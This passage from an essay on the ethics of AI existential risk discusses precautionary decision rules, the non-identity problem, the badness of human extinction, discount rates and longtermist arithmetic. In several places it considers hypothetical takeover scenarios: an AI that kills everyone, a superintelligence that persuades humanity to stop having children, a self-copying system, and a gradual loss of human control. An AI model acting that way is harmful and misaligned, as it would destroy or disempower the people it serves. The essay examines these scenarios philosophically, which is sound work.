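In the example, a permanent loss is only ten times as bad as full success is good. Many people would rate human extinction as much worse than that. The example also assumes that staged release always catches a hazard in time. In the next table, it does so nine times out of ten, and the permanent loss occurs otherwise.

| Size of the permanent loss | Go fast below | Proceed in stages up to | Stop above |
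|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 34% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 7% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.08% | 0.08% |

Someone who puts the chance of a hazard at 10% would proceed in stages if the loss were 1,000 but stop if it were 10,000. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence about a system and still disagree about whether to allow it, because they value the survival of humanity differently. Much of that difference depends on whether they count people not yet born.

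If staged release can fail at all, its greatest regret rises to at least 1,000, so minimax regret now favours stopping, however rare the failure is. Another proposed rule rejects any option that could lead to an outcome below a set limit. With a limit of −500, it would rule out both fast and staged release. These rules avoid a debate about how likely a failure is, but their results depend entirely on whether someone lists that failure as possible.

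The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that an extreme loss can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis even if its probability is very small. He was writing about climate change but listed runaway computer systems among comparable dangers. Scientists have limited data for estimating how widely outcomes may vary, so they cannot rule out results far worse than any they have seen. This gives the probability distribution a fat tail, meaning that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.

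An extra unit of consumption also becomes more valuable as people get poorer. With relative risk aversion of 2, it is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. If each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before, every halving adds the same amount to the expected value of an extra unit in the future, so the total has no limit. Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means people should give up almost everything they have to guarantee a little more consumption in the worst cases.

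Weitzman did not take this result literally. He suggested limiting the total by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on that value. In the example, stopping after ten halvings, when people have about a thousandth of their present consumption, gives half the total of stopping after twenty.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. People accept small risks of death for modest benefits, so they don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. If the theorem applied generally, we would also have to spend without limit on every conceivable disaster. Nordhaus added that a climate catastrophe would happen only if governments failed to learn and change course in time.

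His case against infinite values is as strong for AI as for the climate. The hope of changing course is less convincing for AI, because a sudden loss of control might leave nobody able to respond. Weitzman was right that an analysis can depend mostly on the size and probability of its worst case, and there is less evidence for these numbers than for any others.

### Repeated exposure to ruin

The risk analyst Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors made a different case for precaution in 2014, when they wrote about genetically modified crops. They distinguished ordinary losses from ruin, which a person or species can suffer only once. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin within *n* exposures is

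1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each exposure carries a 1% chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is 63% after 100 exposures and more than 99% after 500. A gambler who wins on average will still lose everything eventually if every bet carries the same chance of bankruptcy. An average over many gamblers would hide this, because the winners' gains raise the average without helping those who are bankrupt.

*What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, published on Read's website, applies the precautionary principle to harms that can spread through a whole system. Ordinary risk management is enough when the harm stays local and has a known upper limit. For example, a person crossing a road risks, at worst, their own death. A released AI system that copied itself across the internet could do harm with no such limit.

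Repeated exposure makes ruin certain in the long run only if the risk from each exposure stays high enough. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and research cuts the risk by a tenth each time, the total chance of ruin is under 10%, however long people continue. The argument also doesn't apply to a single gamble, because the risk has no chance to accumulate. It applies more strongly to a race in which developers release a series of increasingly powerful systems and safety research doesn't keep up.

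People who reject AI would still face ruin from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. If these together carried a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly succumb to them eventually. An AI system that halved this risk would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk each year, so even if launching it carried a 1% risk of extinction, the total risk would be lower than without it after about 20 years. Nobody knows whether AI would lower or raise those other risks, and Taleb and his co-authors' argument provides no way to find out.

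The record of earlier warnings is mixed. Sunstein notes that the leading examples once used for the worst-case rule, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. That should make people less confident about applying the rule to a new technology. But if a warning about extinction came true, no one would be left to record it, so past false alarms are weaker evidence about dangers of that kind.

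### Can precaution pass its own test?

The most serious objection to precaution is that precautions can also be dangerous. Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids both regulation and inaction, because each carries some risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that most versions apply only to serious threats, and that the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This answers the general objection, but not cases where the precaution itself might cause a catastrophe.

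Steel points out that requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't fully solve the problem, because evidence that a precaution is itself harmful may also reach that level. He therefore requires consistency, so the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Among the precautions that pass, decision-makers should prefer the cheapest. Steel would let them adjust the level of evidence, the seriousness of the harm and the strength of the response to suit each case, as long as they don't use uncertainty to justify endless delay.

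A rule against anything that might cause a permanent loss would fail this test for AI. It would forbid building superintelligence, but also a worldwide ban on building it if enforcing the ban might lead to permanent tyranny. A rule that required credible scientific evidence of a permanent loss could support a ban if there were such evidence about AI but not about enforcing the ban. If there were credible evidence about both, the rule would forbid the ban too, and supporters would need a milder precaution.

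The same conflict arises when people apply the principle to the welfare of AI systems. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that we cannot rule out that some advanced systems matter morally, so institutions should protect them and perhaps give them a limited legal status. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) considers a version of the principle that would depend only on whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. It concludes that this version is not really an improvement, because it could cover many systems and waste protection on those that feel nothing. Protecting a system that might be conscious could also make it harder to shut down one that might be dangerous, so a principle that required both protection and shutdown on the basis of mere possibility would contradict itself.

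Bostrom worries that a pause might never end or might require a powerful control apparatus. Both worries also apply to a ban on superintelligence. A permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's future prospects depended on the technology. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as computing became cheaper, because governments would have to watch more people to stop anyone from building a forbidden system.

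These dangers change the result in the first table, which gave stopping a value of 0 in every case. If stopping could also lead to a permanent loss of 1,000, its worst result would be as bad as that of going fast, and maximin would favour stages. If stopping had more than a 6% chance of leading to that loss, its expected loss would be more than 60, and stages would have a higher expected value even if the technology were certain to be hazardous. But if staged release could also fail permanently, every option would have the same worst result, and maximin could not rank them.

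Supporters of precaution can reply that a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible because a parliament can repeal it. A ban becomes permanent only if something else keeps it in place, such as a ruler who can ignore opposition. This reply works well for a law that grants narrow powers supervised by independent courts, but less well for a worldwide surveillance system, which might prevent its opponents from organising.

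The kind of precaution a government chooses therefore matters. Inspectors who check large data centres need less power over ordinary people than officials who monitor every computer. Limited powers are also easier to withdraw, though they may fail if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less hardware. France's Charter for the Environment, which has constitutional force, calls for temporary, proportionate measures and for procedures to assess the risk. According to the economist Alan Randall, officials need less evidence to justify a precaution that is likely to produce more evidence about the threat. This favours staged release with serious testing over a ban during which nobody studies the danger.

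Governments can prepare for such decisions without agreeing on a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares the problem to defence planning, where planners prepare for a war they think unlikely if it would be serious enough. The report recommends that governments decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans, such as the arrival of AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

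A government could use events of this kind to decide when to tighten a restriction. To loosen one, it would need evidence that developers could control the systems, and that evidence might still be inconclusive when a temporary ban was due to expire. A ban that lapsed unless officials proved that the danger remained could end just as the risk was growing, while one that continued until developers proved their systems safe could last indefinitely. A legislature could instead require a vote for each renewal, which would keep the ban from becoming permanent by default but would leave protection against an irreversible loss to a majority that might change.

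## Can we wrong people who do not exist yet?

Only living people can vote to renew or lift a restriction on AI, but many of the people who would suffer a permanent loss are not born yet. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several grounds for duties to future people, and these grounds differ most over losses that nobody can repair or compensate for.

### What the living might owe

John Rawls made duties to later generations part of a general theory of justice in 1971. He asked how much people would agree to save if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. At first he had to assume they cared about their descendants, because no generation can be sure that earlier ones saved anything for it. Later, he instead required them to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*,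 the resulting "just savings principle" requires people to keep adding to savings only until just institutions are secure. After that, each generation must maintain those institutions and leave at least the equivalent of what it received.

A generation that uses up a mine can satisfy Rawls's savings principle by leaving better machines, but it could not make up for permanent tyranny by leaving more wealth, because Rawls thought the purpose of saving was to secure just institutions. The principle is less helpful about extinction. Rawls mostly took the number of future people as given, so he explained how to treat them but not why there should be any.

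The philosopher Hans Jonas gave priority to ensuring that future people exist. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he told people to act so that the effects are "not destructive of the future possibility" of genuine human life. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, explains Jonas's reasoning that humans are the only known creatures that can take moral responsibility, so morality would disappear with them. Jonas thought people may gamble with their own lives but never with the existence of humanity, and that no benefit could compensate for losing that gamble. His rule gives little guidance if every option carries some risk of extinction, and people who disagree about what makes human life "genuine" will disagree about what the rule forbids.

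The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) that the living are trustees of the planet's natural and cultural wealth. Each generation inherits this wealth, may use it, and must pass it on with its quality, its variety and people's access to it intact. Trustees can make up for many losses by replacing one asset with another of equal worth. But they must also conserve options, so an irreversible decision could breach the trust even if it did no obvious damage. Brown Weiss was writing about the environment, and it is less clear which options a trustee of technology would have to preserve.

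Other philosophers appeal to rights. Some critics reply that people who don't exist can't have rights. Future people have no rights now, but they will once they exist, and we can already damage the interests those rights will protect. Someone who buries broken glass in a wood can injure a child who is born ten years later. Philosophers disagree more deeply about what rights are for. The "will theory" says that a right gives its holder the power to demand or waive something, and distant generations have no such power over us. The "interest theory" says that a right protects an interest, so its holder need not be able to enforce it. The interest theory seems better here, since babies have rights they can't enforce.

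If later people have a right to subsistence, the living can damage farmland without violating it as long as they leave another reliable way to produce food. A loss violates a right when later people have no means of restoring what the right protects.

Sufficientarians believe that everyone has a claim to a decent life, and that claims to anything better are weaker or don't exist. They may set the threshold by basic needs, by what people are able to do and be, or, as Rawls did, by the conditions for just institutions. Timmer, in *Intergenerational justice and freedom from deprivation*, uses several thresholds, and meeting the lowest takes absolute priority over benefits above the highest. For sufficientarians, a permanent loss wrongs every generation it leaves below the threshold, but it may wrong nobody if people remain comfortably above it. Hendlin (2014), in *The Threshold Problem in Intergenerational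 Justice*, objects that people who set fixed thresholds overestimate our ability to predict how societies and ecosystems will change. If so, leaving later generations room to adapt may protect them better than leaving them a fixed stock of anything.

### How a policy can harm nobody

All these accounts except Jonas's depend on what we owe to later people, and Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is hard to say how we could wrong them. Suppose a government can let companies automate the economy quickly or slowly. Quick automation makes everyone richer for 150 years. After that, people depend on systems they can neither control nor remove. Their lives are still worth living, but their well-being is 50, on a scale where 0 is a life no better than never existing. Under the slow policy, the people alive at that time would have a well-being of 80.

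The policy also affects who is born, because it changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and so, on the usual view, is a different person. The European Commission estimated in 2014 that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. Automating an economy would change far more lives than Erasmus has.

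These differences multiply. Suppose that any couple who would exist under both policies have a 90% chance of having the same child under both, which is much too high. If *s* is the share of one generation that would exist either way, and we treat the two parents' chances as independent, the share in the next generation is

0.9 × *s*².

If 90% of the children of people alive today would exist under both policies, the share falls to 73% among grandchildren and less than 4% in the fifth generation, who would be born about 150 years from now. With a realistic figure in place of 90%, practically nobody in that generation would exist under both policies.

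The people who suffer the results of quick automation therefore can't complain that the slow policy would have been better for them. They would never have existed under it. Parfit's "non-identity problem" arises when we add two plausible claims:

- An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- An act is wrong, or makes the outcome worse, only if it is bad for someone.

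It follows that quick automation harmed nobody and that the government did nothing wrong, although it gave up a well-being of 80 for one of 50.

A few philosophers accept this conclusion. David Boonin thinks such policies seem wrong to us only because low well-being usually means that someone has made a person worse off, and we forget that this case is different. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* observes that people who keep the difference clearly in mind still think the policies are wrong.

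The problem also covers fewer AI harms than one might expect. If the bad effects came in 30 years instead of 150, most of the adults who suffered them would be people alive today, and the policy would harm them in the ordinary way.

### Ways out, and what they cost

Parfit concluded that we should give up the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, quick automation is worse because the people who exist under it have worse lives than the people who would have existed instead. This view works well if 10 billion people would be alive under either policy. But if quick automation led to 17 billion people, their total well-being would be 850 billion, compared with 800 billion for 10 billion people under the slow policy. Someone who adds up well-being should then prefer the quick policy. By the same reasoning, a vast population whose lives were barely worth living could be better than a smaller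 one that flourished, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Ranking outcomes by average well-being avoids this result but implies that it is wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier.

On the impersonal view, too, nobody has a grievance. If later people lived under permanent tyranny, the view would imply that the world contained less well-being than it might have, but not that anyone had wronged them.

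People can be wronged by a violation of their rights even if it doesn't make them worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to have a child and sell it into slavery for $50,000. Without the contract, they would have had a different child. The slave's life is worth living, yet many people would say that the couple violated the child's right not to be a slave. James Woodward similarly argued that an airline agent who refuses to sell someone a ticket because of his race wrongs him even if the plane later crashes. A government could therefore wrong future people by adopting a policy that leaves them under rulers they can't remove, even if they would never have existed without that policy.

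Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive would presumably waive such a right. That seems hasty, because people can be glad to exist and still resent what someone did to them. The argument also seems to condemn an enslaved couple whose child is bound to be born a slave. One answer is that Kavka's couple, unlike the enslaved couple, exploit their child for profit. That answer also applies to quick automation, since the living would take the extra income and leave later people with the damage, but it would not explain what was wrong with a reckless policy from which nobody gained.

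Brown Weiss gives rights to each generation as a group, so those rights do not depend on which people are born. But it is hard to see why a group should have a complaint if none of its members has one.

We could instead change the definition of harm. In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser (2009) defend a threshold account, under which an act can harm people by bringing them into existence below a decent standard of life. Quick automation then harms everyone who ends up at 50 if the threshold is 60, but none of them if it is 45. A generation that couldn't avoid causing harm is excused under this definition if it kept the harm as small as it could.

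On its own, this definition leaves out obvious harms. A thief who steals a rich man's car doesn't push him below any plausible threshold. Defenders therefore often count an act as harmful if it either leaves someone below the threshold or makes an existing person worse off. Harming people already alive may then be worse than doing the same to people whose existence depends on the act, because it can be harmful in both ways. Parfit disagreed. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same disability in the same number of children. One treats fetuses that already exist, while the other asks women to delay pregnancy, so different children are born. He thought it would make no moral difference which programme a government cancelled.

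The threshold account's greatest weakness is that it permits any reduction in well-being that leaves people above the threshold. If quick automation reduced later people's well-being from 80 to 65, and 65 was still above the threshold, none of them would have a complaint. What the threshold includes also matters a great deal for AI. People whom AI systems looked after well but who had no say in how they lived would be above a threshold that covers only food, health and safety, but below one that also includes self-government.

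Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman think an act can harm someone without making them worse off overall. In Shiffrin's example, a gold bar falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head. You gain overall, but the blow still harms you. It is hard to explain when such a harm makes an act wrong, since a surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save their life also causes injury and pain. Bonnie Steinbock says that parents can wrong a child, rather than harm it, by creating it without a reasonable prospect of the things that make life good. This keeps the ordinary meaning of "harm", but she still needs a cutoff much like the threshold.

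Another reply comes from the debate about historical injustice. Slavery affected who was later born, so its victims' descendants can't easily claim that it made them worse off. The philosopher George Sher argues that later failures to repair the injustice can still wrong them, because those failures happen when they already exist. Similarly, if a government could still withdraw a harmful AI system in 2200, refusing to do so would wrong the people alive then, regardless of what had caused them to be born. This argument no longer applies once the harm is irreversible, because later governments can do nothing about it. All the responsibility then lies with those who took the irreversible step.

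None of these replies solves every case. Appeals to rights and thresholds explain, with fairly few difficulties, why it is wrong to cause a loss that leaves later people destitute or enslaved. Only an impersonal comparison explains the wrong when later people are well off but much worse off than the different people who would otherwise have existed.

### If nobody comes after us

Extinction leaves no later people to harm. Someone who never exists can't fall below a threshold, and few philosophers think that anyone has a right to be born. If people had such a right, a couple who chose to have no children would violate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the threshold account may therefore give us no reason of justice to prefer a future full of flourishing people to one with nobody in it.

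Even if we cannot wrong people who do not exist yet, human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. If humanity survives, other people will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

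Torres separates going extinct, an event that may involve pain, terror and early death, from being extinct, the condition that follows. On "equivalence views", extinction is exactly as bad as going extinct, while on "further-loss views", being extinct makes it worse. On "pro-extinctionist" views, humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence, though most people who hold such views condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

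Suppose a catastrophe kills 99% of humanity. On an equivalence view, killing the last 1% would add about 1% to the loss. Parfit thought these last deaths would matter far more than all the earlier ones, because they would also prevent everything the survivors and their descendants could have achieved. Bostrom's launch dates are based on the equivalence view, since he counts only the remaining years of living people as a loss.

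Torres imagines that a superintelligence uses sound arguments to persuade everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out peacefully over 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing about this is bad if people really choose freely, but on a further-loss view it could be one of the worst things that ever happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* allows that people might have a duty to have children for the sake of others who already exist. The last generation, for instance, would grow old with nobody younger to look after it.

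Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and doubts that AI will kill everyone, but still thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent extinction. A violent end would kill more than eight billion people, and knowing that nobody would remain could also cause a despair that other disasters don't.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it prevents millions of births, ends rational life and civilisation, causes pain or death, and traumatises people. She accepts only the last two, because only existing people can have reasons to reject a principle. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism rules out giving possible people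 a claim to exist. But if it gave them one, we would need to explain why ordinary couples may ignore that claim by not having children.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, suggests that humanity is valuable in itself, apart from the happiness of its members. People who value a great work of art want it to survive, but they need not want as many such works as possible. Similarly, we could have reason to sustain humanity without a duty to create as many happy people as we can. This avoids the worst difficulty of adding up well-being, but it is unclear what "humanity" means. Frick imagines each generation starting from scratch, knowing nothing of those before it, and says the species would survive but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns questions whether humanity is anything more than the people who make it up. If Frick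 is right, AI could destroy part of humanity's value without killing anyone, for example by ending people's role in making their own culture.

Samuel Scheffler argues that many things that give life meaning, such as looking for a cure for cancer or passing on a tradition, depend on there being people after us. He thinks many of us would lose interest in them if we learned that humanity would soon end. This makes extinction bad for living people in a way that Bostrom's count of life-years leaves out, although a sudden, unexpected extinction would not have this effect. Scheffler also says that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so people who value friendship or music have a reason to want humanity to continue even if they would never learn of its end. Others argue that extinction would leave human projects unfinished, such as reaching a complete scientific theory of the universe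 or achieving world peace.

Reasons of this kind depend on what people happen to care about. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to postpone extinction will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, and that impartial reasons may eventually favour ending the species. He might be right about the very distant future, but his argument doesn't weaken the case against an extinction that would cut off the projects of people living now.

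McKinnon argues that it can be wrong to create a danger of extinction even if extinction never happens. People need some security to live valuable lives, and such a danger takes that security away from everyone who lives under it. Future generations therefore have a complaint about extinction risk, because they may have to live with a threat that earlier people created.

People who agree that extinction would be bad may also disagree about who counts as human. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include a superintelligence that had killed every member of our species. Under that definition, the killing would be mass murder but not human extinction. Someone who feared only that intelligence would disappear from the universe could then regard the outcome as survival.

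### Which AI harms wrong whom?

The table applies these accounts to the permanent harms that people fear from AI. "Later people" are those whose existence depends on the decision.

| Possible harm | Does it wrong people already alive? | Does it wrong later people? | What else does an impersonal view count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | No, because there are none | All the good lives that would have followed |
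| People freely stop having children | No, if the choice is truly free | Only if the last generations fare badly | All the good lives that would have followed |
| A few people rule permanently | Yes, if they lose their self-government | Yes, if they have a right to self-government or need it for a decent life | The better lives that others would have had under free government |
| People slowly lose influence to AI | Perhaps not, if they gain from it | Yes, if they have a right to self-government or need it for a decent life | The better lives that others would have had with more influence |
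| Nobody can withdraw a harmful AI system | Yes, if it makes them worse off | Yes, if it leaves them below the threshold | Any loss above the threshold |
| Life stays comfortable but far below what was possible | Only if they lose benefits they had a claim to | No | The whole difference |

The case against letting AI kill everyone doesn't require a theory of future people, because all but a few extremists agree that killing eight billion living people is wrong. Future people matter when we ask how much risk is acceptable, or what we should give up to reduce it.

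The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is harder to account for on a person-affecting view, because it may not harm the people who let it happen, and the people it does harm may exist only because of it. Whether it wrongs anyone could depend entirely on whether a decent life requires self-government. Comfort alone is probably not enough, since most people would object to living comfortably without self-government.

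A permanent ban on superintelligence could produce the outcome in the last row. The ban might wrong sick people alive today if it denied them a cure they had a claim to. But on the threshold account, later people who lived comfortably without the technology would have no complaint, even if other people could have had far better lives with it.

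## How much should distant generations count?

Someone who accepts that we owe something to future people still has to decide how much a loss in 200 years matters compared with a loss today. Economists do this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit or harm counts for less with each year of delay. At 3% a year, a dollar in 200 years is worth about a quarter of a cent now.

### Why economists discount the future

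The Ramsey rule adds together two reasons for discounting:

ρ = δ + γ*g*.

Here ρ is the discount rate, δ is the rate of pure time preference and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Relative risk aversion, γ, also measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. So even someone with no pure time preference would give less weight to a dollar that went to richer people in the future.

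The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, for whom the rule is named, rejected pure time preference. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The economist Nicholas Stern largely agreed in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He set δ at 0.1% a year, solely to account for the chance that humanity would die out. William Nordhaus replied that discount rates should match the returns people get on their investments, and he set δ at 1.5%.

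| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Weight left after 200 years, from δ alone | 82% | 5% |
| γ and growth | 1 and 1.3% | 2 and 2% |
| Full discount rate (ρ) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value now of $1 trillion of damage in 200 years | $61 billion | $17 million |

The table uses a constant growth rate. Nordhaus expected growth to slow, which would narrow the gap, but the two men would still disagree enormously about how heavily to weigh damage two centuries away.

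Nordhaus had a good reason to look at markets. If ordinary investments earn 5.5% a year, a government that instead funds a climate project earning 1.4% leaves future generations poorer than they could have been. A very low δ can also imply absurd sacrifices. In the simplest growth model, where investments always earn a return *R*, the best share of income to save is (*R* − δ)/(γ*R*). The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that with a 4% return and Stern's values, this formula gives 97.5%, but he attributed the result to γ rather than δ. Raising γ to 3 lowers the share to about a third without treating later people as less important.

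Market returns are also weak evidence about what we owe to distant generations. They reflect how people weigh their present against their own future, or themselves against their heirs, and people born in 2200 have no part in setting them. The investment argument works only if people invest the money, pass it on, and can use it to repair the damage. Money could not repair a permanent loss of self-government, and after extinction nobody would be left to inherit it.

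Discounting for growth makes sense for money but not for life itself. A rich person gains less from another dollar than a poor person does, but doesn't lose less by dying. If a year of life is equally good for everyone, then as people get richer, the value they place on an extra dollar falls by γ*g* a year, so the number of dollars they would give for a year of life rises by γ*g* a year. This cancels the discounting for growth and leaves only δ. At Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, one death today would count as much as 20 deaths in 200 years, or more than three million in 1,000 years, which few people would defend.

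Growth could also turn negative after a catastrophe. If consumption fell by 0.5% a year and γ were 2, the Ramsey rule with Stern's δ would give a discount rate of −0.9%, so a dollar of damage would count for more the later it occurred.

### The case that the long future dominates

If well-being stays constant, everything after the next 200 years makes up 5% of the value of the future when δ is 1.5%, and nearly all of it when δ is zero. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares the 5,000 years of recorded history with the time that may be left. Humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth could remain habitable for about a billion years.

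In 2003, Bostrom compared delaying civilisation's growth with risking extinction. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of that time. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save as much. People who want the largest total of good lives should therefore care far more about whether humanity survives than about how soon it gets a powerful technology.

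The philosopher Toby Ord made the case to a wider audience in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI. Greaves and MacAskill defend a more general view, strong longtermism, which holds that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper distinguishes a claim about which actions are best from a claim about what we ought to do. The best action may not be one we ought to take, because people may have a right not to take it.

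Someone can support longtermism without valuing the creation of extra people. They might, for example, want to prevent a permanent tyranny over the people who will exist anyway.

### Thorstad's calculation

Many longtermists think both that the future is immensely valuable and that extinction is quite likely. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that these beliefs fit together badly. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then

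*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, this is only 4*v*, because a species in that much danger probably won't last long.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth this century plus the future that follows it, or *v* + *V* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

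*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out. If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. If *r* were 2%, the chance of survival would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival would be worth 50 centuries, so the gain would again be 0.1*v*.

A tenth of a century for eight billion people is 80 billion years of life, which is worth a great deal of effort. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its size would gain about ten months of one person's life. Thorstad thinks it might be better to lift several people out of poverty, though some longtermists claim that even minute reductions in risk are worth more than anything we could do for the poor.

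More hopeful assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. When *r* is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would gain only 0.56*v*. If the value of each century grew with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth would gain 4.5*v*.

The gain becomes vast only if the danger soon passes. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to *s*. Cutting this century's risk by *f* now gains

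*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The next table gives the result in centuries of value, again with *r* = 20% and *f* = 10%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

(One sentence in Thorstad's draft gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.)

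Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes humanity will reduce it by becoming wiser and more united, but India and China each already hold more than 15% of the world's people. Uniting the world would give either government less than seven times as many people to protect, and so less than seven times as much reason to reduce the risk. Others hope settling other planets will make humanity safe. In an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad replies that settlement mainly protects against natural disasters such as asteroids, and Ord puts natural risks at only one in 10,000 this century. A hostile AI or an engineered disease might follow people into space.

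Thorstad leaves out the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay replying to him, points out that humanity might have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once, whereas it faces the danger of nuclear war every year. A benign superintelligence might then protect people from everything else. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and describes this as a subjective judgement.

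Even a small chance of lasting safety changes Thorstad's result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then gain 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about ten centuries, which is about 100 times the original answer. However, an AI that could prevent every later catastrophe would need lasting power over everyone, which could be a form of lock-in. If it governed badly, each later century might be worth little or worse than nothing.

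Uncertainty about a constant risk also makes a long future more likely. At Stern's risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. According to the essay, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower figure is right. A known risk halfway between the two would give a chance of only 0.4%.

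These replies support much of the longtermist argument, but not Bostrom's arithmetic as it stands. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people often confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over a very long time. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk below about one in two million per century. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is much easier than keeping risk that low for so long, and correspondingly less valuable.

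### Can anyone foresee effects that far ahead?

So far we have assumed that people can tell which actions reduce the risk. Tarsney gives several reasons to doubt this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Political and economic experts often forecast badly, their accuracy falls as they look further ahead, and nobody has a good record of forecasting more than a century ahead. Societies may also be chaotic, so a tiny difference now could lead to a large, unpredictable one later.

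This problem is smaller when an outcome is permanent. Later events will overwhelm the effects of most of what we do today, but if humanity dies out, it will stay extinct. Anyone who wants to affect the distant future therefore has more reason to prevent irreversible losses than to design good institutions for the year 5000.

Preventing a catastrophe doesn't guarantee a permanent gain, though, because another catastrophe may follow. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on public health, which would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. To be cautious, he assumes the million dollars would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. If eight billion people lived on Earth from then on, preventing extinction would be better only if events that cancelled the gain happened less often than about once every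 60 million years. If the money were 1,000 times as effective at preventing extinction, the threshold would be about once every 60,000 years.

Space settlement would make the stakes far larger, but also harder to believe in. In one of Tarsney's scenarios, people live on planets much as they do now, with an average of 300 million per star. In another, each star powers computers that run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the computer scenario would contribute about 30 million times as much expected value per star as the certainty of the planet scenario. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people willing to maximise expected value in such situations. On some plausible views of the world, however, it depends heavily on these tiny probabilities.

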